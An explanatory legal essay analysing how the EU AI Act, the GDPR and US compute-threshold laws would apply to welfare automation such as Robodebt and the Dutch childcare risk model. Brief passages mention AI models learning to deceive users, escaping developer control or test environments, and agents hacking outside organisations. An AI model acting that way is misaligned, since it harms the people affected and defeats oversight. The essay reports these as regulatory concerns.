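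The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives examples of what counts as AI and what does not, though only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition covers. Under the guidelines, machine learning systems count as AI, including fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. A database query that lists everyone who meets a chosen criterion does not count, nor does a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures.

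It is harder to tell whether expert systems and regression models count as AI under the Act. Expert systems draw conclusions from rules written by specialists, such as which symptoms point to which disease. The Commission treats them as AI even though people write the rules, so a benefits program that chains together hundreds of eligibility rules could arguably be classified either way. Regression is an old statistical method that estimates an outcome by weighting known facts. The Commission excludes some uses of linear and logistic regression because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". That passage concerns software for mathematical optimisation, so it probably does not exempt a regression that scores benefit claimants, but an agency that wanted to avoid the Act could cite it.

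The legal blog Data Protection Report complained in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that the guidelines' examples had no obvious underlying logic and magnified the contradictions in recital 12. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the exclusion of machine learning systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, and concluded in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidelines "add to the confusion".

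The confusion matters because agencies choose how to build their systems. Suppose an agency trains a model and learns that single parents and people who have recently moved make the most mistakes. Officials then write a table that gives 10 points for each of these traits, and the agency checks anyone with 20 points. The table selects many of the same families as the model would, but the agency can say that people wrote its rules. One could reply that the rules came from the data, so people did not define them "solely". The guidelines do not settle this question.

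### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) matters most for welfare. It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- someone supplies or uses an AI system
- the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics
- the resulting score leads to worse treatment
- that treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour

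The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025), which are also non-binding, interpret several of these conditions broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Worse treatment includes being picked for an extra inspection, even if the person loses nothing by it. This is a clear advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, because it is still uncertain whether risk selection affects people significantly enough for that article to apply. The ban can still apply when an official makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important part in it. When an authority checks the system, the agency has to show that the scoring is legitimate.

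Most of the Commission's welfare examples depend on whether the data are relevant. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from whether the household has an internet connection, but it may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. Other examples concern the severity of the response. A municipality may not withdraw benefits from residents whom a system rates as untrustworthy because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

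Relevance can be hard to judge. In another example, a job centre scores unemployed people partly on marital status, chronic illness and addiction. The Commission says these have no apparent connection with deciding who needs support, and compares the example to Poland's former profiling of the unemployed. But a chronic illness often affects what work someone can do, and a job centre that ignored it might offer the wrong help. Austria's AMAS algorithm used health impairments and care responsibilities for roughly that reason. If the Commission's example is right, AMAS may have a problem under the AI Act that the Austrian litigation over the GDPR did not address.

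Fraud detection itself remains legal. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the guidelines as allowing scoring for fraud or credit risk if it has a clearly defined purpose and follows EU or national law. This gives governments some room to avoid the ban by passing legislation, much as they can under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR. But a national law that declared nationality relevant to fraud, for example, would still have to comply with EU law on discrimination and data protection.

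### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Recital 42 gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, but the tool counts as a high-risk system.

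In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" refers to the evidence, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to the lack of human involvement. An agency can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision. But the Article 5(1)(d) ban should still apply if an officer reviews a prediction based on a man's age, address and nationality, because the review adds no fact about any crime. The European Commission also requires any additional evidence to be "real, substantial and meaningful", which is meant to stop police from avoiding the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile.

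A single genuine fact can still make a large difference to whether a use is permitted. In one example the Commission permits, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial uses a tool trained on criminal histories as well as age group, income, employment and social behaviour. The judge has to find valid grounds for detention, so the decision does not rest on the profile alone. The example does not limit how much the variables other than criminal history may contribute to the score.

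The ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. The last exclusion matters most for benefits and taxes. According to the Commission, a tax authority that searches everyone's returns for likely criminal offences, using dual nationality and number of children, would normally break the ban. A tool that looks for irregularities in tax returns falls outside the ban, even if the checks turn up evidence of crimes. Welfare agencies mostly look for irregularities, so this ban will rarely apply to them, though the ban on social scoring might.

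### Faces, bodies and emotions

Three more bans concern information that software can extract from people's bodies. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras. Police may search for images of one suspect, but they may not collect images of one group after another until they have nearly everyone. The ban does not cover voice recordings, or databases completed before February 2025 that are no longer being expanded, although data protection law still governs the use of those databases.

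Article 5(1)(g) bans AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as measurements of the face or voice, to deduce their race, religion, philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include health, disability or nationality. The ban would not have covered the citizenship indicator in the Dutch risk model either, because the indicator came from official records rather than biometric data. Police and others may still label or filter biometric data that they hold lawfully. According to the Commission, the ban covers a system that is supposed to deduce race from a voice, but not one that sorts people by skin colour.

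Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies to governments as employers and as operators of schools, including when they recruit staff or admit students. It does not protect people who deal with the state in other roles. For example, a benefits office may not monitor its own staff with software that analyses voices on telephone calls for signs of anger or stress. It may still use the software on claimants, under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, even though they probably have more to lose from a wrong guess.

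### Live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) forbids police to use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: finding missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or locating someone suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

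These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them, and a state may choose to allow none. Police then generally need permission from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Under Article 5(3), nobody may base a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. This rule is the part of the bans most similar to Article 22, and it protects people from being arrested merely because a camera matched their face.

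Limiting the ban to "real time" identification leaves a large gap. Police who may not scan a crowd during a demonstration can record it and run the faces through a database the next day. The Act treats this as high-risk and adds some safeguards. The delay makes little difference to people who fear being identified at a demonstration.

### Robodebt and the Dutch risk model under the Act

Robodebt would almost certainly have fallen outside the Act because it would not have counted as AI. People wrote its rules, and the Commission lists a program that averages past figures among its examples of software that is not AI. The averaged income could be called an "inference" only in the everyday sense, because the program did not work out for itself how to estimate anything.

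Even if Robodebt had counted as AI, the social scoring ban would have fit it poorly, because a calculated debt is not obviously a score that evaluates a person. A court would have to stretch the ban to cover it. Robodebt did match other parts of the ban, since income is a personal characteristic, the calculations covered several years, and demanding money that someone does not owe is plainly unjustified.

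The Dutch model is a harder case. The tax administration trained it on correct and incorrect applications, so it was probably AI, unless its technique falls under the unclear exclusion for regression. It scored parents on personal characteristics, including citizenship and number of children. A high score led to an extra check and could delay the award, which is enough to count as worse treatment.

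Whether the model evaluated parents "over a certain period of time" is less certain. The Commission says that a one-off rating using data from one very specific context should not count. The model produced a new score whenever a parent applied or reported a change. The department could have argued that each score was a separate one-off rating, and parents could have replied that the system kept reassessing the same families.

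The last condition looks easier to meet. The Dutch data protection authority found that the department had no objective justification for treating applicants without Dutch citizenship differently, and "unjustified" treatment is one of the two alternatives in the ban. The ban would probably have covered the model while it used citizenship. Without that indicator, the model would probably have been a permitted high-risk system, because the department could have argued that the remaining indicators were relevant to whether an application was correct.

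The European Commission gives an example that resembles the Dutch scandal and refers to it in a footnote. In the example, a tax authority's AI system uses low income, dual nationality and other factors to place people in categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", and those people lose their childcare benefit and the chance of an ordinary repayment plan. These elements were separate in the Dutch case. The Dutch model counted dual nationals as Dutch, and the label of intent or gross negligence came in at the recovery stage, after the model had run. The example therefore shows that the Commission would ban such a system, but not that it has judged the one the Dutch used.

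| System | Is it AI? | Does a ban apply? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Dutch risk model, with citizenship | Probably | Probably, as social scoring | Probably, if no ban applies |
| Dutch risk model, without citizenship | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Dutch database queries by nationality | Almost certainly not | No | No |
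| Dutch fraud blacklist | No | No | No |

The database queries retrieved the records of every Ghanaian or Bulgarian applicant, the kind of filtering that the Commission excludes from the definition. The GDPR fines covered those queries, the risk model and the blacklist, but the AI Act would have applied only to the risk model.

### Benefit systems as high-risk AI

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. They include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

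An agency could argue that a fraud score used only to select claims for checking falls outside Annex III because it does not evaluate eligibility. That argument would have been weak for the Dutch model, which looked for applications where the parent was not entitled to everything they had claimed. Article 6(3) exempts some systems listed in Annex III that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people, so an agency cannot use that exemption for a model that scores claimants.

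The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it for human oversight under Article 14. The agency using it must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The agency must also tell people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

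Under Article 27, a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The body has to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must explain who will oversee the system and how the body will respond if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems.

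In the Dutch case, an honest assessment would have required the department to write down, before the first parent received a score, that parents without Dutch citizenship would face more checks. But the tax administration gave the data protection authority wrong or incomplete answers about nationality, so its assessment might not have been honest either. An agency also doesn't need anyone to approve its assessment before it switches the system on. Green's proposal is considerably stricter because the public would have to approve the agency's justification first.

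A new Article 4a makes one part of the assessment easier by allowing agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. They may do this only if other data would not suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. An agency could use it to check whether a postcode or a family's size was acting as a proxy for ethnicity. If someone else built the system the agency uses, the article permits this check but does not require it.

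### The 2026 amendments

Article 4a comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 to simplify the AI Act. The regulation's most important change for welfare is to delay the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The duties generally apply to systems already in use only once their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that starts using a model on 1 December 2027 could run it unchanged for another 32 months, while an office that starts two days later has to comply immediately. The bans have no such grace period for systems already in use.

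The same regulation added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks these bans if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably can and lacks adequate safeguards, while a user breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists the two together as a ninth prohibited practice.

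The new ban has little to do with state decisions, but it shows that the list of bans can grow fairly fast, since it took effect less than five months after legislators adopted it. The European Union justified it by the widespread use of "nudification" apps since the original Act. A ban on a form of welfare scoring would need the same kind of evidence and, because the Commission cannot add bans by itself, the same full legislative procedure. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Governments in the Council would also be voting to restrict themselves, unlike when they banned nudification apps.

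### Are the bans too narrow?

Like the 1995 rule that Bygrave called a house of cards, each ban has several conditions, and a government avoids it if any one of them is not met. *EU AI Act unpacked #24*, by the law firm Freshfields, instead describes the Commission's interpretation as "notably broad" and warns companies to check whether a ban applies to them. The Commission does interpret "score" and "unfavourable treatment" broadly, but it cannot remove the conditions that the legislators wrote into the article.

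The bans are weakest in policing and border control, where the state has the most power over people. Police may combine data about someone's social behaviour from several contexts if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the consequences are proportionate. Border control areas do not count as publicly accessible, so the restriction on live facial recognition does not apply there. Border guards may also use software intended to detect lies from a traveller's face, since the ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education.

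In its examples, the European Commission says the social scoring ban may cover a surveillance system in a refugee camp that assesses who might abscond. But it says the ban does not cover using camp data, including how well people complied with the rules, to make resettlement decisions if the authorities follow migration law, though a refugee being watched in a camp could hardly tell which of the two is happening.

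The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it, so it can cover a private contractor but not a police force that borrows an intelligence agency's system for ordinary policing. The Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. But an outsider who wanted to challenge a government's use of the exclusion would need to know what the system was for, and governments seldom disclose that.

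The main argument for narrow bans is that breaches are easy to recognise. A school that buys software to measure pupils' attention from their faces knows it is breaking the law, and an inspector can establish the breach without calculating an error rate. A ban on "unfair AI" would cover more but would let an agency's lawyers dispute every case. Clarity is especially valuable when many national authorities must apply the same words, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision of the bans as highly fragmented.

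This defence works well for the bans on scraping and on emotion recognition at work, but much less well for the ban on social scoring, which matters most to people on benefits. Deciding whether a context is "unrelated" or a treatment "disproportionate" takes the same kind of case-by-case judgement that a broad ban would. A benefits agency reading the guidelines today can be fairly sure that it may not score people on their use of social media, but much less sure whether it may score them on their postcode, their rent or how often they have moved house.

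## Bans by function compared with rules based on capability

A capability-based rule applies whatever the system is for, so a benefits agency's doubts about postcodes and rent would not arise under it. The EU, California and New York have passed such rules, which are triggered by the amount of computing power used to train a model. The rules place duties on the company that develops the model rather than the agency that uses it.

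### What the thresholds trigger

Article 51 of the EU AI Act deals with general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros. A model with high impact capabilities counts as posing "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

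The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing that the model is not that capable, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The current text of the law also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a protein model whose training used a tenth of the threshold.

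The Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, but only if the risk is specific to the most capable models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets this as a separate condition, so high capability alone would not justify designating a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments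 of risks from their internal use of the models.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

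New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the main differences are that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state every two years.

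A wrongly refused benefit is not a catastrophic risk under either state's law. Robodebt's false debts would not have counted either, however large the total, because the program did none of the three listed things. New York's law would probably not cover an agency that trained its own very large model. The bill published by the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines the "person" who can be a developer as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body.

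### Five systems under three kinds of rule

The table below applies current EU rules to four systems that failed, even if they ran outside the EU, and to a present-day AI agent. An agent is a program that uses a general-purpose model and can take actions, such as looking up records or sending letters. The agent in the table reads a benefit claim, drafts the decision and issues it.

A "yes" has different consequences in different columns. A ban makes the use unlawful, whereas Article 22 still permits it under a suitable law.

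| System | Function-based ban (AI Act, Article 5) | Effect-based right (GDPR, Article 22) | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No; almost certainly not AI | Yes, where the computer raised the debt alone | No |
| Dutch risk model | Probably, while it used citizenship | Uncertain; most likely where a high score delayed a payment | No |
| SyRI | Possibly, if it was AI | Uncertain; analysts reviewed the people it flagged | No |
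| MiDAS | Probably not; it seems to have followed written rules | Yes for about 40,000 findings by the computer alone; doubtful for about 23,000 involving staff | No |
| AI agent that issues benefit decisions | Not for deciding claims as such, though it is high-risk | Yes, unless an official meaningfully considers each decision | Probably, if it runs on a leading model, but only its developer has duties |

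SyRI is the hardest to classify. It merged records from unrelated contexts, such as fines and education, which is the kind of mixing that the ban on social scoring targets. But the court could not establish whether SyRI did more than compare data.

A ban based purely on function would cover any software, not just AI. One that forbade debts based on estimated income would have covered Robodebt, but legislators would have had to foresee the problem.

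The four older systems fall far below the computing thresholds. Robodebt involved no training. If staff trained the Dutch model on 100,000 past applications with 50 facts about each, and the software went through them 1,000 times with ten operations per fact, training would have taken 5 × 10¹⁰ operations. The EU threshold is 200 trillion times higher. The model would still fall below it even if the real figures were a thousand times larger.

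These systems did harm because the offices using them could stop a payment, demand money or seize a tax refund, and because the people affected had to prove the computer wrong. Neither condition requires an advanced model. A more capable program might have done less harm in Australia if it had detected that someone claimed benefits just after their shifts ended.

A government relying only on a capability threshold would have missed all four systems. But they predate today's general-purpose models, so they can't show that future failures will also come from simple software.

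### Renamed purposes and nominal reviewers

Function-based rules give an agency a reason to describe its system as having a different function. The European Commission gives examples of benefit systems that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list, including one that only recommends which official should assess an application. An agency could present its fraud score as a similar routing tool, one that sends some claims to ordinary staff and others to investigators. The rule against exempting systems that profile people would not prevent this, because it applies only to systems on the list, and the agency would argue that its tool is not on it.

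The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit such relabelling. They take into account how the provider describes the system in all its materials, from technical documents to advertising, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label just by stating that high-risk uses are excluded if the rest of the material promotes them. This should work fairly well against a software company, which has to tell customers what its product does. It is a weaker check on an agency that builds its own system, since the agency writes all the documents and has no customers. The agency could not avoid the high-risk list by hiring a contractor, because the list also covers systems used on behalf of public authorities, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* points out.

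Adding a nominal human reviewer is a more serious problem for Article 22 than for function-based rules, because a fraud-scoring system has the same function whether or not an official looks at the score. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. An agency would still have to make the oversight work, but it could not avoid the high-risk category by adding a reviewer.

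### Lists that lag behind uses

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a broader case against rules based on use in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that legislators cannot foresee what people will do with increasingly general models, so any list of uses will be incomplete. They add that some risks arise before anyone uses a model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, for example, its users may be unable to detect this and could be among its victims.

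They also think that attempts to close the gaps make such rules far too broad. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill considered in 2025 that would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. On their reading, a business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement.

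The AI Act addresses incomplete lists by requiring the Commission to review the high-risk uses every year. The review helps only after somebody has noticed a harmful use, and the government took years to do so with Robodebt.

But Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the most advanced general-purpose systems. They explicitly exclude narrow ones, such as software that processes insurance claims, and accept that impact assessments might be reasonable when an insurer or bank uses AI to decide claims or loans. Their argument therefore gives little reason to drop function-based rules for welfare. Agencies have been assessing claims, looking for fraud and recovering debts for decades, so the important uses are well known.

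### One agent, many functions

AI agents make it harder to define a system's purpose. Suppose a benefits office installs an agent to help with correspondence. The agent tells a caller when the office opens, translates a letter and passes a file to the right department. It then finds that a claimant's bank statement does not match her application, asks her for an explanation, receives none and writes a refusal. Only the last few steps clearly concern eligibility, but the same agent carried out all of them without anyone assigning it a new purpose.

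The EU has no separate rules for AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the existing rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents, though it describes its thinking as preliminary. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

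Whether the office's agent is high-risk depends partly on who determines its purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT determines its purpose, not its provider. The European Commission's draft gives much more weight to the provider's description. If the provider presents the tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the tool's purpose.

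The Commission's reading seems closer to the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. That reading would also make many general assistants high-risk unless their providers clearly rule out such uses. If the provider rules them out and the benefits office uses the agent to decide claims anyway, the office takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the purpose. The office would then have to document and test a system whose underlying model it did not build.

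*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that an agent's provider start by listing every outside action the agent can take, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider would then work out which laws each action triggers. For the benefits office, the list would show that an agent bought for correspondence can also refuse claims. The office could then block that action or send every refusal to an official.

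An inventory is useful only while it remains accurate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot at present meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Article 22 of the GDPR has an advantage here because it does not depend on a list of purposes or actions. It applies if the agent refuses a claim that no official has considered, even when the office bought the agent to translate letters.

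### Why computing power is a rough measure

The main argument for computing thresholds is practical. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the computing used in training correlates strongly with what a model of a given type can do, and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also spares small developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a threshold lets regulators act early, and rejects tests of a model's abilities as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk.

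But developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more computing power after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It performed better when given more time to work on a question, so some of its ability came from computing done after training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, though its training almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Caputo (2025) similarly warns that rules built around ever-larger training runs will work less well if developers stop relying on such runs.

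*Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the AI Act nor the US executive order that once set a similar threshold imposes a duty based on the computing a model uses when it answers. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or giving a model more computing power when it answers. California counts later fine-tuning, which addresses part of this problem but not the extra computing used when a model answers.

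The computing needed to train a model of a given ability also falls over time. If it falls by two thirds each year, matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 0.7 × 10²⁵ next year. The EU would presume that this year's model poses a systemic risk, but not next year's, though both can do the same things. But larger training budgets also push more models over a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer among the most advanced.

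Defenders of thresholds generally accept this and want regulators to update the number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel update it regularly. The EU requires its Commission to change the threshold when necessary, while SB 53 only has a state department recommend changes each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and notes that regulators rely on the figures developers report.

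Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that updating the number does not settle what to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs, or the computing that another model used to produce the training data. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to commission a definition that is based on the capabilities relevant to the risks and could change over time. Such a definition would be closer to what these laws are meant to prevent, but developers could no longer tell from a single number whether the law covers them.

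Even a perfect measure of capability would not protect someone on benefits, because it would show which models could help build a weapon or break into a computer network, but not which agency is about to stop their rent money. Defenders of computing thresholds do not claim otherwise, since they are mostly concerned with catastrophes.

### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead of the model or its use. Their example would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They don't settle on what duties the law should impose, which could range from publishing information to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

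There are two main arguments for basing the trigger for regulation on the company rather than the model. The first is that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to revise the trigger as often. The second is that some dangers come from how a company behaves and not from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important technique, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together that are more dangerous as a group than any one alone.

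One objection is that a developer could split into several companies to stay below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at this level that evasion would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers. They think the largest companies would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

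American law mixes the two approaches. SB 53 uses computing power to decide which models it covers and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. New York adopted the same revenue test when it amended the RAISE Act. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would bind all developers of the most advanced AI. Critics fear the industry would capture it or its rules would stifle development. Lawfare argues that careful design and a supervising agency can limit both risks.

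None of these proposals would cover a benefits office, but the same reasoning suits public authorities. An entity-based rule could apply to every agency with the power to stop a payment or raise a debt, whatever software it runs. An agency could not avoid the rule by calling a system a routing tool or writing the system's rules by hand. The Australian MP Kate Chaney's bill on automated decisions comes close to such a rule.

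### Are these approaches rivals?

The two approaches mostly cover different harms. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still sell its model to an office that wrongly refuses thousands of claims. Even if every agency in Europe complied with Article 22, that would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

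New York regulates developers through the RAISE Act and state agencies through the LOADinG Act. According to the New York State Senate, the version of the LOADinG Act passed in 2024 required "continued and operational meaningful human review" when an agency used an automated system to help deliver public assistance. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* notes that this version also required impact assessments.

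The governor signed amendments to the LOADinG Act in February 2025. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) describes the amended law as requiring human review of automated decision-making systems "that use AI". If its scope is that narrow, a system like Robodebt in New York might fall outside both this law and the RAISE Act, which covers large models, because Robodebt used no AI.

The two approaches compete for legislators' attention and regulators' staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about the most advanced models, arguing that use-based rules should not be "the first resort" for them. A government would be mistaken to apply this advice to automation in general, because none of the four failed systems in the table involved such a model.

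Developers and agencies also depend on each other when an agency buys an agent. Suppose 30 benefits offices run agents built on the same model, and the developer updates it. The new version reads the yearly total on a payslip as one month's pay, so all 30 offices start refusing honest claims. Each office sees only a few puzzling complaints, while the developer could have found the mistake with one test. But the duties for systemic risk probably don't require that test, because misreading a payslip is not a danger specific to the most capable models.

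Whoever built the agents would have to test them again after the update, and would need the developer to tell them what had changed. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date documentation of their models' abilities and limits for those who build on them. This duty generally applies to models of any size, but the Act exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. An office that built its agent on a small open-source model would therefore have no right to the documentation, and would have to find the payslip error itself.

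## Enforcing the rules: detection, penalties and repair

If an AI agent misreads payslips and nobody tests for the mistake, the claimants it refuses are the most likely to notice. Each gets one letter, which may not mention a computer. A claimant who suspects a mistake cannot tell whether it affects only her or everyone with the same kind of payslip, so she does not know whether to phone the office or go to a regulator.

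### Telling people about automation

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions covered by Article 22 has to tell people so without being asked. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

The form of the notice matters as well as its content. Danish authorities wanted to train an AI system on about 3,000 files from students who had applied for a disability supplement. *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI trained on 3,000 student aid files* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the country's data protection authority, in an opinion of June 2024, rejected a web notice and required one by post or digital mail. Denmark then legislated, and the legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (Chambers, 2026) lists amendments to the student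 grant act among the country's specific rules on AI in public bodies. In November 2026, Rijo was still asking whether the system was running.

Australia relies on general published statements. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies any use of a program that makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people. The policies must include the types of decision and personal information involved (Carroll, 2026, *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*). "Substantially shapes" is broader than Article 22's "solely", so an agency cannot avoid the duty by having a clerk confirm each result.

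Agencies have disclosed little about their automation under the older freedom of information rules. All 23 agencies in the Australian information regulator's review had published the general information the law requires, but only four disclosed their automation. Going by the percentages Carroll gives, nine others referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. The new duty is more specific, but a privacy policy can satisfy it without revealing a bad formula. For Robodebt, the department could have truthfully written that a program used tax records to make decisions about debts, and nobody could have learned from this that the program averaged people's income.

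Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act creates a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide their case. That duty came with a grace period when the 2026 amendments took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). For now, people dealing with European benefits offices mostly depend on the GDPR.

### What an explanation must contain

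The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It did so because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court held in a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. The court that had to enforce this judgment was unsure what information the company had to give her, so it asked the Court of Justice.

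According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. Giving her only the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

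If this standard had applied to Robodebt, the department would have had to tell the casual worker in the earlier example that it had divided her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and so assumed she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was claiming. She would have seen the mistake at once. The Polish mother in Utrecht might have learned that her risk score was 0.86 but would have been 0.78 if she were Dutch. Anyone who asked for such an explanation would have learned that citizenship affected the score.

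Publishing source code, as a court ordered for Spain's BOSCO, lets experts search for mistakes that affect thousands of people, but a claimant needs an explanation of what happened in her own case.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets to refuse an explanation. If an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A country may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Idaho's department refused to explain its care budgets on this ground. Under the Court's approach, a judge would at least have seen the formula early in the case.

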